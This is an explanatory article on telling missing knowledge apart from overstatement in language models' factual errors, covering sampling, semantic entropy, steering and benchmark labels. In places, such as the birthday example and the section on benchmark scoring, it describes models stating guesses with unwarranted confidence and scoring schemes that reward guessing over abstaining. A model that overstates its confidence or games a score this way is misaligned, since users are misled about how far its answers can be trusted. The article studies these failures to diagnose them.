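# Telling missing knowledge from overstatement in language models' factual errors

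## Why one wrong answer can have several causes

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They produce text piece by piece, and they can answer many factual questions without a search engine or a document to draw on. A question put to a model in this way is a closed-book question: whatever the model gets right has to come from its parameters, the billions of numbers that training has set. Some of the answers are false, and a false answer usually reads as smoothly as a true one. Researchers call such plausible falsehoods hallucinations. Their causes matter because the remedies differ. More training data can supply a fact that a model lacks, but a fact that the model already holds and fails to produce probably needs another kind of repair, as Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) argue in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*

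Suppose a user asks a model where Barack Obama was born, and the model answers "Chicago". The correct answer is Honolulu. A leading model of 2026 is unlikely to get such a famous fact wrong, but the error has at least four possible explanations, which also apply to errors about rarer facts.

A model may answer wrongly because its parameters don't hold the fact, which is missing knowledge. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an obscure person, Brenda Johnston. A model with no information about her may still complete "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of" with "Portland". Or the parameters may hold the fact, but the ordinary question doesn't retrieve it, which is recall failure. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2023) describes a case where a model can finish a memorised sentence about Abraham Lincoln's birth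 in Hodgenville but can't answer "Which city was Abraham Lincoln born in?"

A third account is false association. Obama's name and "Chicago" occur together so often in the training text that the model strongly links them. That link gives the right answer to a question about where he began his political career, but the wrong one here. The last account is weak inference, a guess from indirect cues. Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze (2019), in *E-BERT*, found a clear instance in BERT, an early language model from Google. BERT gave Italian as the native language of Daniel Ceccaldi, a French actor with an Italian-sounding name. A model can guess a birthplace from a name in the same way.

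More than one of these accounts can be true of the same error. Missing knowledge or recall failure can explain why a model didn't answer "Honolulu", while false association or weak inference can explain why it answered "Chicago" instead. A model may have stored the right birthplace and still output Chicago because the link to Chicago is stronger. If it lacks the birthplace, its answer may come from a false association or a weak inference.

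Checking the training text would not settle why a model gave a wrong answer either. *HALoGEN* (2025) sorts errors by whether that text contained the correct fact, an incorrect one (or one taken out of context), or neither, but the first two can overlap. For example, web pages used for training may include both accurate reports that Obama was born in Hawaii and conspiracy theories that he was born in Kenya. A model also may not retain everything it was trained on. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) make this objection in *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models* to tests that treat everything on Wikipedia as known.

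### How a model arrives at an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the next one. The program picks a token, appends it and repeats the calculation. The probability of a whole answer $a$ to a question $q$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the ones before:

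$$P(a \mid q) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(a_i \mid q, a_{<i})$$

A model's one-word answer doesn't show how probable the alternatives were. *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni et al., 2019) reports BERT-large's predictions for the blank in "Francesco Bartolomeo Conti was born in ___", where the correct answer is Florence. The top five candidates, with their log probabilities, were Rome (−1.8), Florence (−1.8), Naples (−1.9), Milan (−2.4) and Bologna (−2.5). If these are natural logarithms, Rome and Florence each had a probability of about 17%, Naples 15%, Milan 9% and Bologna 8%, with roughly a third left for everything else. BERT fills in blanks and does not continue text as a chatbot does, but the same is true of a chatbot's answers.

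The answer also depends on how the program picks each token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one. Sampling draws at random according to the probabilities, so the same question can get a different answer each time it is asked. A setting called temperature controls how strongly sampling favours the more probable tokens. At temperature 1 the program uses the model's probabilities unchanged, and lower values increase the advantage of the more probable tokens. In the example, Florence is about twice as probable as Bologna at temperature 1 and would be about four times as probable at 0.5.

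The model turns its input into these probabilities through a stack of layers, each of which computes a long list of numbers for every token. These numbers, called activations or hidden states, change with every prompt, whereas the parameters stay fixed while the model is in use. Researchers can read the activations with a probe, a small classifier trained to detect some property from them. They can also alter the activations and see how the output changes. Cheang and colleagues describe a path, traced in earlier work, by which a model recalls facts about a person. The early layers assemble information about the person at the position of the name, the middle layers carry it to the end of the prompt, and the upper layers extract the requested attribute. A strong false association can follow the same path.

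Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns the distribution of language from a very large body of text. Post-training then turns this text predictor into an assistant, often through examples of good answers and rewards for preferred ones. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) trace falsehoods to both stages in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. A model can't work out one person's birthday from other people's, so a birthday that appears only once in the training text is hard to learn. If 20% of the birthday facts appear exactly once, their analysis predicts that a pretrained model will be wrong on at least about 20% of birthday facts, even when the text contains no errors. Post-training could in principle teach the model to abstain. But most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either an error or "I don't know". A guess with probability $p$ of being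 right then earns $p$ points on average, which is more than abstaining earns, however small $p$ is.

### Two questions about one error

Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a large openly available model, for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday, with the instruction to give a date only if it was known. Three attempts produced 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. The model probably lacked the knowledge, though three wrong answers cannot prove it. The answers also overstated what the model knew, because giving a date under that instruction amounts to claiming to know it, and the three dates did not agree with each other. That second fault would remain even if one of the dates had happened to be right.

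So a diagnosis has to separate three things. Correctness is whether the answer matches the facts, intrinsic confidence is how strongly the model's computation favours the answer, and expressed confidence is how sure the wording sounds. An answer is overstated when its expressed confidence exceeds the model's intrinsic confidence, whether or not the answer is correct. If a chatbot had the same candidates for Conti's birthplace as BERT and happened to sample Florence, a flat "He was born in Florence" would be correct but overstated. A model whose computation overwhelmingly favours Chicago as Obama's birthplace, and which states Chicago flatly, is mistaken without overstating anything. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) calls such errors "honest mistakes".

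Whether a model knows a fact and whether its wording matches its confidence are separate questions, and any combination of answers is possible. The table shows a wrong answer for each combination. The birthday example comes from a real test, and the other cells are illustrations.

| | Wording matches intrinsic confidence | Wording overstates intrinsic confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Model holds the fact | Nearly every attempt at Obama's birthplace gives "Chicago", stated flatly, though a different phrasing brings out "Honolulu". | Repeated attempts split between "Chicago" and "Honolulu"; the user sees "Obama was born in Chicago." |
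| Model lacks the fact | Attempts at Brenda Johnston's birthplace scatter over many cities; the user sees "Possibly Portland, but this is a guess." | Three attempts at Adam Kalai's birthday give three different dates, none with a hedge (Kalai and colleagues; missing knowledge is the likely reading). |

A model can therefore give a wrong answer both because it did not know the fact and because it overstated its guess. Both are probably true in the birthday case, where supplying the date would fix the error and a hedge would have fixed the wording.

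Intrinsic confidence is the hardest of the three quantities to measure because researchers can't observe it directly. They estimate it from token probabilities or from agreement among repeated answers, and the two estimates can differ. If a model splits its probability between "NYC" and "New York City", neither string has a very high probability, even though the repeated answers all mean the same thing. Diagnosing overstatement depends on the model's confidence in the meaning.

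The literature often blurs these distinctions. Many authors use "hallucination" for any factual error, but Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, reserve it for errors stated without any expression of uncertainty. They audited the text-based papers with "hallucination" in the title at five major conferences between 2021 and 2025 and found that only 35% defined the term as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors who answered a survey, 23 said researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, and 4 said their own work had done so. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) similarly criticizes scoring by correctness alone, because it gives hedged and unhedged errors the same mark.

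Even the term "confident error" has two meanings. Kim and colleagues call a response confident if it contains no hedge. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) sorts errors into four types by knowledge and certainty, and it measures certainty inside the model. The birthday answers are confident by Kim and colleagues' definition but would very likely count as uncertain in *HACK*.

### Calibration and discrimination

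Any method that estimates confidence attaches a score to each answer, and there are two ways for such a score to be good. It is calibrated if, among the answers with score $p$, a share $p$ are correct:

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{score} = p) = p$$

Expected calibration error is a common summary of the failures. To compute it, researchers group answers by score, take the gap between average score and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each by the group's size. Discrimination is how well the score separates individual correct answers from wrong ones.

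Yona and colleagues give an example of a score that is perfectly calibrated but can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time and every answer gets a score of 0.6. Out of 100 answers, exactly 60 are correct, so the expected calibration error is zero, but the 40 wrong answers have the same score as the correct ones.

The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. In the example, all 60 × 40 = 2,400 such pairs are ties, so the AUROC is 0.5, the value for pure chance. Conversely, scores can discriminate perfectly but be very poorly calibrated. If every correct answer scores 0.52 and every wrong one scores 0.51, the AUROC is 1.0, the maximum, despite the poor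 calibration.

For confidence scores on realistic factual questions, Yona and colleagues report published AUROC values mostly between 0.70 and 0.85. At 0.80, if you pair a wrong answer with a correct one, the wrong answer gets the higher score about a fifth of the time. Good average performance is therefore not enough to diagnose a particular answer, and confidence scores tend to miss errors that come from a strong false association.

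### What it can mean for a model to know a fact

Much of the disagreement about whether a model "knew" an answer comes from different meanings of "know". The simplest meaning is getting the answer right. *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* introduced a benchmark, LAMA, that counts a model as knowing a fact if it fills in a blank correctly. Poerner and colleagues objected that a correct answer may be a lucky inference. BERT correctly gave French as the native language of the actor Jean Marais, but it could have inferred this from Jean being a typical French name. When they removed questions in which the name contains the answer (the maker of the Apple Watch) or suggests it through such associations, the accuracy of BERT's smaller version fell from 29.2% to 20.2%.

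Other definitions depend on whether the model has stored the fact. Allen-Zhu and Li distinguish memorising a text from being able to extract its facts. They trained small models on invented biographies of 100,000 people, then trained them further on questions about half of those people and tested them on the rest. When each person had only one biography, in a fixed format, the models could reproduce the text but answered almost none of the test questions. Varying the wording and sentence order of the biographies raised accuracy sharply. A model can evidently store a fact in a form it cannot use to answer questions, and Calderon and colleagues accordingly define stored facts and known facts by different tests.

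Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, avoid relying on any single output. For them, knowledge of a fact is a matter of ranking correct answers above plausible wrong ones, and it comes in degrees:

$$K = \frac{\text{pairs in which the correct answer scores higher}}{\text{all pairs of a correct and a wrong answer}}$$

Among Conti's five candidate birthplaces, Florence scores higher than Naples, Milan and Bologna and ties with Rome at the published precision. $K$ is therefore 3/4, since a tie doesn't count as a win here. On the fill-in-the-blank test, the same model gets either full marks or none, depending on a difference too small to show in the published scores. The result also depends on where the scores come from. Gekhman and colleagues call the knowledge external when the scores come from the model's token probabilities and internal when they come from its intermediate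 computation, for instance through a probe. The internal figure can be higher.

Philosophers generally ask for more. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, applied five philosophical definitions to language models. One defines knowledge as true belief that coheres with other beliefs. A model would have to favour a claim over its alternatives, along with everything that follows from it, and favour nothing that contradicts it. A model that completes one sentence about Germany's capital with "Berlin" and a paraphrase with "Hamburg" fails, and most fill-in-the-blank studies don't check for this. Another definition adds a justification, which a model might supply through a rationale or a citation. A third, from virtue epistemology, requires that the belief come from aiming at the truth. Fierro and colleagues suggest that for a model this might mean showing that its computation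 recalled the fact rather than guessed it. A fourth, pragmatic definition requires a known fact to support correct predictions about related matters, so a model that knows which team Lionel Messi plays for should also get his city of residence right. The last treats knowledge as too basic to analyse. For a model, they interpret this as the fact being present in an internal "knowledge bank", though they knew of no one who had found such a component. When they surveyed 100 philosophers and computer scientists, the two groups preferred different definitions.

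*The Polite Liar* (2025) takes a more sceptical position. It denies that language models have knowledge or beliefs as people do, but holds that their outputs work as knowledge claims, so critics can fault an output that is more assertive than the evidence available to the system supports. On this view, we can still ask whether a model overstated its answer, even if the question of what it knows has no deep answer.

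To diagnose errors, it is enough to ask whether the model holds the fact according to a stated test. One correct answer suggests that it does, if guessing and hints can be ruled out. But repeated failures show only that the prompts used did not elicit the fact, so "missing knowledge" always means missing as far as the test could show.

### Truthfulness and honesty

The distinction between false answers and overstated ones is similar to an older one in AI safety, between truthfulness and honesty. Owain Evans and colleagues drew that distinction in *Truthful AI* (2021). A truthful system avoids stating falsehoods, while an honest one avoids stating what it does not believe. Neither property requires wide knowledge. In a post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, Evans notes that a system can be truthful while giving vague answers or refusing to answer.

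A model that is internally certain Obama was born in Chicago, and says so flatly, is untruthful but honest. The flat birthday answers are neither truthful nor honest, if they convey a claim to know. Recall failure is harder to classify. Li and colleagues count faithful expression of what a model knows as part of honesty, and Simhi and colleagues use "dishonest" for answers that conflict with knowledge the model holds. By that standard, a model that stores Honolulu and outputs Chicago is dishonest, even if its computation on that occasion favoured Chicago throughout. The classification depends on whether a model's "belief" is what its parameters store or what its computation favours when it is asked. The second reading seems better suited to diagnosis because it distinguishes failing to retrieve a fact from failing to report uncertainty. It also avoids implying deceit when nothing in the error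 supports that. *Truthful AI* reserves the word "lies" for falsehoods that something has actively selected for.

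## Asking the same question many times

The easiest way to learn more about a wrong answer is to ask the model the same closed-book question again. A researcher can sample ten or a hundred answers. The share that are correct tests the model's knowledge, and the agreement among all the answers, right or wrong, tests its intrinsic confidence. Liang, Song and colleagues (2024) note in *Learning to Trust Your Feelings* that the test of knowledge requires a correct answer to compare with, which is often hard to get. Agreement can be measured from the sampled answers alone.

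### Three sets of ten answers

Entropy is a common measure of how much the answers disagree. To compute it, put answers with the same meaning into one group, and let $p_k$ be the share of answers in group $k$:

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

The entropy is 0 if all the answers agree. For ten answers, the maximum is ln 10, or about 2.30, reached when they all differ.

| Ten answers to one question | Share correct | Entropy |
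|---|---|---|
| Ten different wrong answers | 0% | 2.30 |
| Nine identical wrong answers, one right | 10% | 0.33 |
| Five right answers, five identical wrong ones | 50% | 0.69 |

For the second row, the calculation is −(0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.095 + 0.230 = 0.325.

Suppose the first row describes ten attempts at Brenda Johnston's birthplace. The model didn't recall the fact in any of them, and its computation made no city much more likely than the others. Missing knowledge is the likely explanation. Whichever city the user sees is a weak inference at best, so stating it flatly would be an overstatement.

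Suppose that nine attempts at Obama's birthplace give Chicago and one gives Honolulu. Intrinsic confidence is high and the favoured answer is wrong, which is what a false association would produce. But a person can be born in any of thousands of cities, so the one correct answer is unlikely to be luck, and the model probably holds the fact in some form. If the question had offered only two options, one right answer in ten would be almost no evidence of that. Because the model favours Chicago so strongly, giving that wrong answer without hedging overstates its confidence only slightly.

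In the third row, the model has two plausible answers, Honolulu and Chicago. It seems to have some information favouring Honolulu, but not enough to make it more probable than Chicago. Giving either answer without hedging would be an overstatement, even if the answer were correct.

Neither measurement can replace the other. Nine right answers and one wrong one also have an entropy of 0.33, because the formula ignores which group is correct. One right answer and nine different wrong ones give the same 10% as the Chicago case, but an entropy of 2.30. Combining the two measurements into a single score loses this information. DreamCatcher, a labelling tool that Liang and colleagues built, adds up four scores for each answer, among them its similarity to the correct answer and the similarity of the model's answers to one another. Agreement therefore raises the total even when nine identical answers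 are wrong. The tool then labels every answer above the median score as correct, so about half the answers are labelled correct regardless of how much the model knows. Its labels matched a human annotator's in 81% of 200 cases.

### From highly known to unknown

A plain count of correct answers treats all attempts alike, but the answer a model ranks first is a better guide to its ordinary behaviour than one it gives only occasionally. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) separated the two with a four-level scale, which they built to study the effects of fine-tuning on unknown facts. They put each question to the model with ten different prompts, each beginning with four sample questions and their answers. For every prompt they took one greedy answer and 16 sampled answers at temperature 0.5, which gave 10 greedy and 160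 sampled answers per question.

| Level | Greedy answers | Sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Right with every prompt | Not needed for the label |
| Maybe known | Right with some prompts | Not needed for the label |
| Weakly known | Never right | Right at least once |
| Unknown | Never right | Never right |

Brenda Johnston's birthplace would be "unknown". Obama's would be "weakly known" in the nine-to-one case, as long as Chicago was the greedy answer with every prompt. In the five-to-five case, small differences between prompts would probably change the greedy answer, which would make the fact "maybe known".

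Gekhman, Yona and colleagues found that the "unknown" label was less reliable when they used fewer prompts. A fact can look unknown because one particular set of sample questions led the model to answer incorrectly.

The top level also has a weakness, since a model can infer the right answer as consistently as it can recall it. BERT infers from the name Jean Marais that the man speaks French, and it would probably give the same answer however many times it was asked. The scale also ignores intrinsic confidence. It labels a fact unknown whether the model gave the same wrong answer 170 times or a different one each time.

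Researchers still use the scale, but often leave out its middle categories. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) keeps only the highly known and the unknown facts. This gives a clean contrast for an experiment, but it removes the cases that are hardest to diagnose, including two of the three in the table of ten answers.

### Semantic entropy

The best-known method for measuring agreement is semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023). Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues developed it further in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024) to catch what they call confabulations, claims that are both wrong and arbitrary. In their example, a model is asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib. Given the same prompt, it sometimes answers with the correct protein variant, KRAS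 G12C, and sometimes with G12D.

The first of the method's three steps is to sample answers at temperature 1, ten in the main experiments. The researchers also sample one answer at temperature 0.1, treat it as the model's best attempt, and judge whether it is correct.

The second step groups the answers by meaning. Two answers belong in the same group if each entails the other in the context of the question. For example, "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" entail each other as answers to "What is the capital of France?", although "Paris" entails nothing on its own. Another language model judges whether one answer entails another. The program compares each new answer with one member of every existing group and starts a new group if none matches.

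The third step adds up the probabilities of the answers in each group and computes the entropy over the groups:

$$P(C \mid q) = \sum_{a \in C} P(a \mid q), \qquad SE(q) = -\sum_{C} P(C \mid q)\,\ln P(C \mid q)$$

Here $C$ is a group of answers with the same meaning, and the program rescales the group probabilities to sum to 1. A simpler variant uses the share of answers in each group, as in the ten-answer table. It doesn't require access to the model's probabilities, and Farquhar and colleagues found that it worked about as well.

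Semantic entropy differs from entropy over exact wordings because it groups answers by meaning. Without grouping, "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris" would count as three different answers, and the model would look confused. Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 for telling right answers from wrong ones, against 0.691 for the version without grouping and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the model's activations. The tests used models from 2023, such as Llama 2 and Falcon. The researchers withheld the source passages that accompany some of the questions because the models made too few errors to study when given them.

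The method needs an extra stage for longer texts. Two biographies of the same person may differ because one starts with family and the other with work, which is unrelated to the model's confidence in either. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 little-known people, split the biographies into 150 factual claims, and generated questions that each claim would answer. They then compared three new answers to each question with the original claim. The method separated true claims from false ones better than asking the model whether a claim was likely to be true.

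Grouping can separate answers that agree or merge answers that differ. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, Llama 2 gave "1998" in one answer and "1 October 1998" in two others. The program treated these as different meanings and reported uncertainty where there was hardly any. The researchers' group, OATML, describes the opposite mistake in its blog post *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024). Asked what encephalitis inflames, a model answered "brain" and "central nervous system", and the program merged the two. OATML estimates that the method takes roughly ten times the computation of a single answer, and considers about five samples plenty.

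High semantic entropy shows that a model has low intrinsic confidence. It doesn't establish that the errors are "caused by a lack of LLM knowledge", as Farquhar and colleagues describe the ones they detect. A model that gives the right target for sotorasib on some attempts may well know the fact, but too weakly to produce it every time. Finding out whether knowledge is missing requires the other measurement, the share of correct answers.

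### Errors that repeat

Low entropy doesn't mean an answer is right. If a model answers Chicago ten times out of ten, the semantic entropy is zero, just as it would be if the model answered Honolulu every time. "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that," Farquhar, one of the method's inventors, said in the University of Oxford (2024) announcement. The reported AUROC already includes such mistakes, since the researchers scored the method on all wrong answers, not only arbitrary ones.

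How much this matters depends on the model. In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) tested four small models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on trivia questions. The AUROC of semantic entropy ranged from 0.752 for Gemma 3 to 0.884 for Llama 3.2. It was 0.844 for Qwen3, but many of Qwen3's answers, both correct and incorrect, had an entropy of almost exactly zero, so the score can't rank them against each other. A probe trained to predict whether the model would answer correctly gave those answers a wider range of scores, and its overall AUROC for Qwen3 was higher, at 0.888.

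A respectable AUROC can hide this problem from someone who needs a low error rate. If a system answers only when entropy is below some threshold, even the strictest threshold lets through every answer with zero entropy, so the error rate can't fall below the rate in that group. Phillips and colleagues found such a floor with Ministral 8B on biomedical questions. Using entropy-based scores alone, they could not reduce errors to 15% of the answers given without declining almost every question. Adding the probe lowered the floor, and across models and question sets the combination usually beat entropy alone. The exception was semantic entropy on a hard set of medical questions, where adding the probe did not reliably help meet target error rates. Unlike semantic entropy, the probe also has to be trained on answers already marked right or wrong.

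Repeated sampling also detects some kinds of error better than others. Hajji, Bouguerra and Arnez (2025) found in *The Map of Misbelief* that semantic entropy was effective at detecting errors about world knowledge but generally poor at detecting answers that contradict a supplied text. Closed-book questions involve only the first kind of error.

### Wrong answers to questions the model can answer

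The methods so far use repeated answers to examine an error after it occurs. In *HACK*, Simhi and colleagues instead started with questions that a model answered correctly every time, then changed the prompt slightly and looked for errors. If the first test was sound, these errors can't come from missing knowledge.

They tested three openly available models, Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, on short-answer questions from two datasets, TriviaQA (trivia) and Natural Questions (real Google searches). The prompt included three sample questions and answers, and each model answered every question six times, once with greedy decoding and five times by sampling at temperature 0.5. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the reference answer exactly.

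| Correct answers out of six | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| All six | 64.6–67.1% | 30.8–34.5% |
| One to five | 3.4–3.8% | 4.7–5.3% |
| None | 29.1–31.8% | 60.1–64.4% |

Simhi and colleagues treated the top row as known and the bottom row as lacking, and set the small middle group aside.

They then asked the known questions again, each time with a different opening. Some openings told the model to be accurate, such as "Provide responses that are completely accurate and fact-based." Others imitated a shy or chatty user, or asked for help with a tricky question. The least neutral one contained spelling mistakes and described a student, Bob, who only needs to get half his test right. The models gave wrong answers to 3.7–13.9% of the questions they had previously answered correctly six times out of six. They still got 4.0–11.9% wrong when told to be accurate. With one of these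 accuracy instructions, Llama changed its answer for Greenland's national animal from the polar bear to the Arctic fox.

In an earlier study, *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) also placed three questions with wrong answers before the real one, which raised the share of errors to 10.6–23.5%. A model that continues text in keeping with what came before may continue the pattern of wrong answers, so the lower figures from ordinary openings are more informative.

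Some of the errors may come from having fewer examples rather than from the new wording, because the first test gave the model three sample questions and the altered prompts gave it one. The percentages also cover only known questions. On TriviaQA, a 5% error rate on about two thirds of the questions is roughly 3% of all questions, compared with about 30% that the models never answered correctly. Errors on known facts were therefore a minority of these small models' errors, but more knowledge would not remove them.

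Simhi and colleagues next measured how certain the models were when they made these errors. They used three measures: the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between the two most probable tokens, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the cut-off that best separated correct answers from errors. By these cut-offs, 9–43% of the errors on known facts counted as certain, depending on the model, the questions and the measure. This part of the study used only the realistic openings and included versions of the models post-trained as assistants.

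Post-training seems to make these errors look more certain. About a fifth of the basic Mistral model's errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, while about a fifth of the assistant version's errors had a probability of at least 0.9. Errors from a larger model, Gemma-2-27B, showed about the same level of certainty as those from the 9-billion-parameter one.

The high-certainty errors might have been noise, since any cut-off misclassifies some cases. Simhi and colleagues therefore checked whether the same questions produced such errors under different openings. On Natural Questions, with certainty measured by first-token probability, the overlap between two openings was 26–41%, against 5–14% for random selections of errors. Something about those questions makes the model give a wrong answer with high certainty. A strong false association would do so, but the study did not test for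 one.

These results also show a limit of repeated sampling under a single prompt. A model can answer "polar bear" almost every time with one opening and "Arctic fox" almost every time with another. Ten samples under either prompt would mostly agree, and the conflict would go unnoticed. Intrinsic confidence therefore describes an answer to a particular prompt, not the model's knowledge of the fact in general.

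### Steering as a check on the labels

Nobody has a list of the facts that a model's parameters hold, so the labels "known" and "lacking" could be wrong without anyone noticing. Simhi and colleagues looked for a second test that did not depend on counting answers, and chose steering, which changes a model's activations while it produces an answer. They recorded the activations for a set of wrong answers and a set of correct ones, averaged each set, and added the difference to the activations for new questions:

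$$E' = E + \alpha\,(F - H)$$

$E$ is the original activation, $F$ is the average for correct answers, $H$ is the average for wrong ones, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push. They applied the push to the 48 attention heads whose activations best distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Attention heads are components that pass information between positions in the text.

The adjustment is the same for every question in a group, so it can't contain the name of Greenland's national animal. If the model gives the right answer after steering, the answer must have come from its own parameters, unless it was a lucky guess. Steering should therefore repair errors on known facts and do little for facts that the model lacks. On TriviaQA it repaired about 13–21% of the errors on known facts and 5–7% of those on facts labelled as missing, so most errors in both groups remained. On Natural Questions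 the ranges were 7–23% and 2–7%, and in one condition with Gemma the two rates were close (7.3% and 4.9%).

If the labels were perfect and steering could only bring out stored facts, the second figure would be zero. One explanation for the repairs is that steering the model away from a wrong answer may produce the right one by chance, especially when there are few possible answers, as with a question about which ocean contains the Java Trench. The other is that the model had stored some of the facts it was labelled as lacking.

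The second explanation could involve far more facts than the 5–7% figure suggests, because steering repairs only some errors even when the model can certainly produce the answer. Suppose steering works equally well on hidden facts and no repairs are due to luck. If it then repairs 18% of errors on known facts and 6% on supposedly missing ones, the model has a third of the supposedly missing facts. The same calculation for each model and prompt type on TriviaQA gives 22% to 56%. Accounting for lucky repairs would lower these estimates, and accounting for hidden facts being harder to bring out would raise them, so they show only that the share may not be small.

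In the 2024 study, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues had tried a simpler remedy, an instruction to give "entirely factual and precise" answers whatever problems the text contained. It corrected 9–51% of the errors on known facts and 0.8–3.2% of the errors on facts labelled as unknown to the model. They attributed the corrections on supposedly unknown facts to a small number of wrong labels.

Both checks support the "known" label better than the "lacking" one. The model had produced the known facts six times in a row, so undoing the effect of the new opening was enough to bring them back. A fact that the model stores but never outputs may not respond to a general push or an encouraging instruction, and would then look the same as a fact it doesn't have.

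### Certainty is not wording

*HACK* uses "certainty" to mean intrinsic confidence. The answers were at most ten tokens long, which left little room for a hedge. The study's names for the four types of error can therefore mislead. For example, it calls a low-certainty error on a fact the model lacks "informed hedging", although the model may not have hedged.

If a chatbot gave all of those answers without hedging, the 9–43% would be wrong but in line with the model's own confidence, so that figure is not a rate of overstatement. The overstated answers would mostly be among the remaining 57–91%, where the model was less certain but the wording would sound just as sure.

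### Why six failures do not prove absence

A model can hold a fact and still get it wrong six times because the right answer isn't very probable. Suppose a question has two possible one-token answers, and the model gives the wrong one a probability of 90% and the right one 10%. Greedy decoding would always pick the wrong answer, and five samples at temperature 1 would all be wrong 59% of the time.

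The lower temperature makes the test stricter. At 0.5, the program in effect squares the probabilities and rescales them, so 10% becomes 1.2%. Five samples then miss the right answer 94% of the time, so the test almost always labels the fact as lacking. The 160 samples of the four-level scale would miss it only 14% of the time, if the probabilities were the same for all ten prompts. But if the right answer started at 1%, they would miss it 98% of the time.

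The labels in *HACK* changed little when the test settings changed. Simhi and colleagues repeated the test on 1,000 trivia questions with ten samples instead of five, with temperatures of 1 and 1.5, with longer answers and with other prompts. On average, two versions of the test gave the same label to 92–94% of the questions. The largest change came from removing all the example questions, which lowered the agreement to about 80%. The model seems to answer few questions correctly about 10% of the time. The labels could still be wrong, because every version of the test would miss a fact that the model has stored but never outputs.

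Temperature also affects measured certainty. When the researchers computed semantic entropy from answers sampled at a temperature of 0.5 instead of 1, even more of Mistral's errors counted as "certain", although its parameters and knowledge were the same. A figure for agreement between answers therefore means little unless the temperature is reported too.

Comparing answers with the reference can also introduce errors. If the reference is "New York City" and the model answers "NYC" six times, exact matching records six failures and marks a known fact as lacking. A manual check found only one such mistake in 40 supposed errors. But the assistant models phrase their answers more freely, and for the part of the study on certainty, Simhi and colleagues added filters for synonyms, shared word stems and small spelling differences. These removed 10–45% of the apparent errors. The filters were deliberately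 harsh and probably removed some real errors too, but the number of failures clearly depends a good deal on how the researcher defines a match.

More samples, a higher temperature and better matching all make a test more likely to find a fact the model can express. None of them helps if the model never outputs the fact in reply to that prompt. Gekhman and colleagues report in *Inside-Out* that some correct answers never appear even in 1,000 samples, although the model's internal scores rank them above the wrong ones.

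## Giving the model source text, a cue or time to think

A different prompt can sometimes bring out a fact that repeated sampling misses. Suppose a model keeps answering "Chicago" when asked where Barack Obama was born, but answers "Honolulu" when the prompt also includes the opening lines of a biography. Its parameters are the same both times, so if the added lines did not reveal the answer, the model had probably stored it and failed to recall it without them.

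The difficulty is that a hint can leave out the answer and still make it easy to guess. What a correct answer shows depends on how often the same hint would lead a model without the fact to the same answer:

$$\frac{P(\text{stored} \mid \text{correct})}{P(\text{not stored} \mid \text{correct})} = \frac{P(\text{stored})}{P(\text{not stored})} \times \frac{P(\text{correct} \mid \text{stored})}{P(\text{correct} \mid \text{not stored})}$$

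Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model has stored a fact, and that a model that has stored it answers correctly 80% of the time when given a hint. If a model without the fact would guess right 4% of the time, a correct answer raises the probability that the fact is stored to 95%. If the hint leaves only two plausible answers, a model without the fact would guess right half the time, and a correct answer raises the probability only to 62%.

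Source text gives the model the context of a fact, and a cue gives it part of the answer. Time to think adds no outside information, because the model writes the reasoning itself.

### Ten questions about each fact

Calderon and colleagues used source text to build a benchmark called WikiProfile. They started from 10,000 Wikipedia pages and ended with 2,150 facts, each with ten questions. One fact is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again.

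| Questions | What the model sees | What they test |
|---|---|---|
| Two with source text | The Wikipedia text up to Paterson's name, either to continue or followed by a question | Whether the model has stored the fact |
| Two direct | "Which bassist started Love and Money with three ex-members of Friends Again?", in two wordings | Whether the model knows the fact |
| Two reverse | "Which band did Bobby Paterson start with three ex-members of Friends Again?", in two wordings | Whether the model knows the fact |
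| Four multiple-choice | The direct and reverse questions, each with four options | Whether the model recognises the answer |

They put each question to 13 models eight times, at temperature 1, with thinking switched off and again with it on. Thinking here means that the model writes intermediate text before its final answer, either because its developer trained it to or because the prompt asks for step-by-step reasoning. Another model marked the answers, and each question received a grade:

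$$g(q) = \frac{\text{correct answers}}{\text{correct answers} + \text{incorrect answers}}$$

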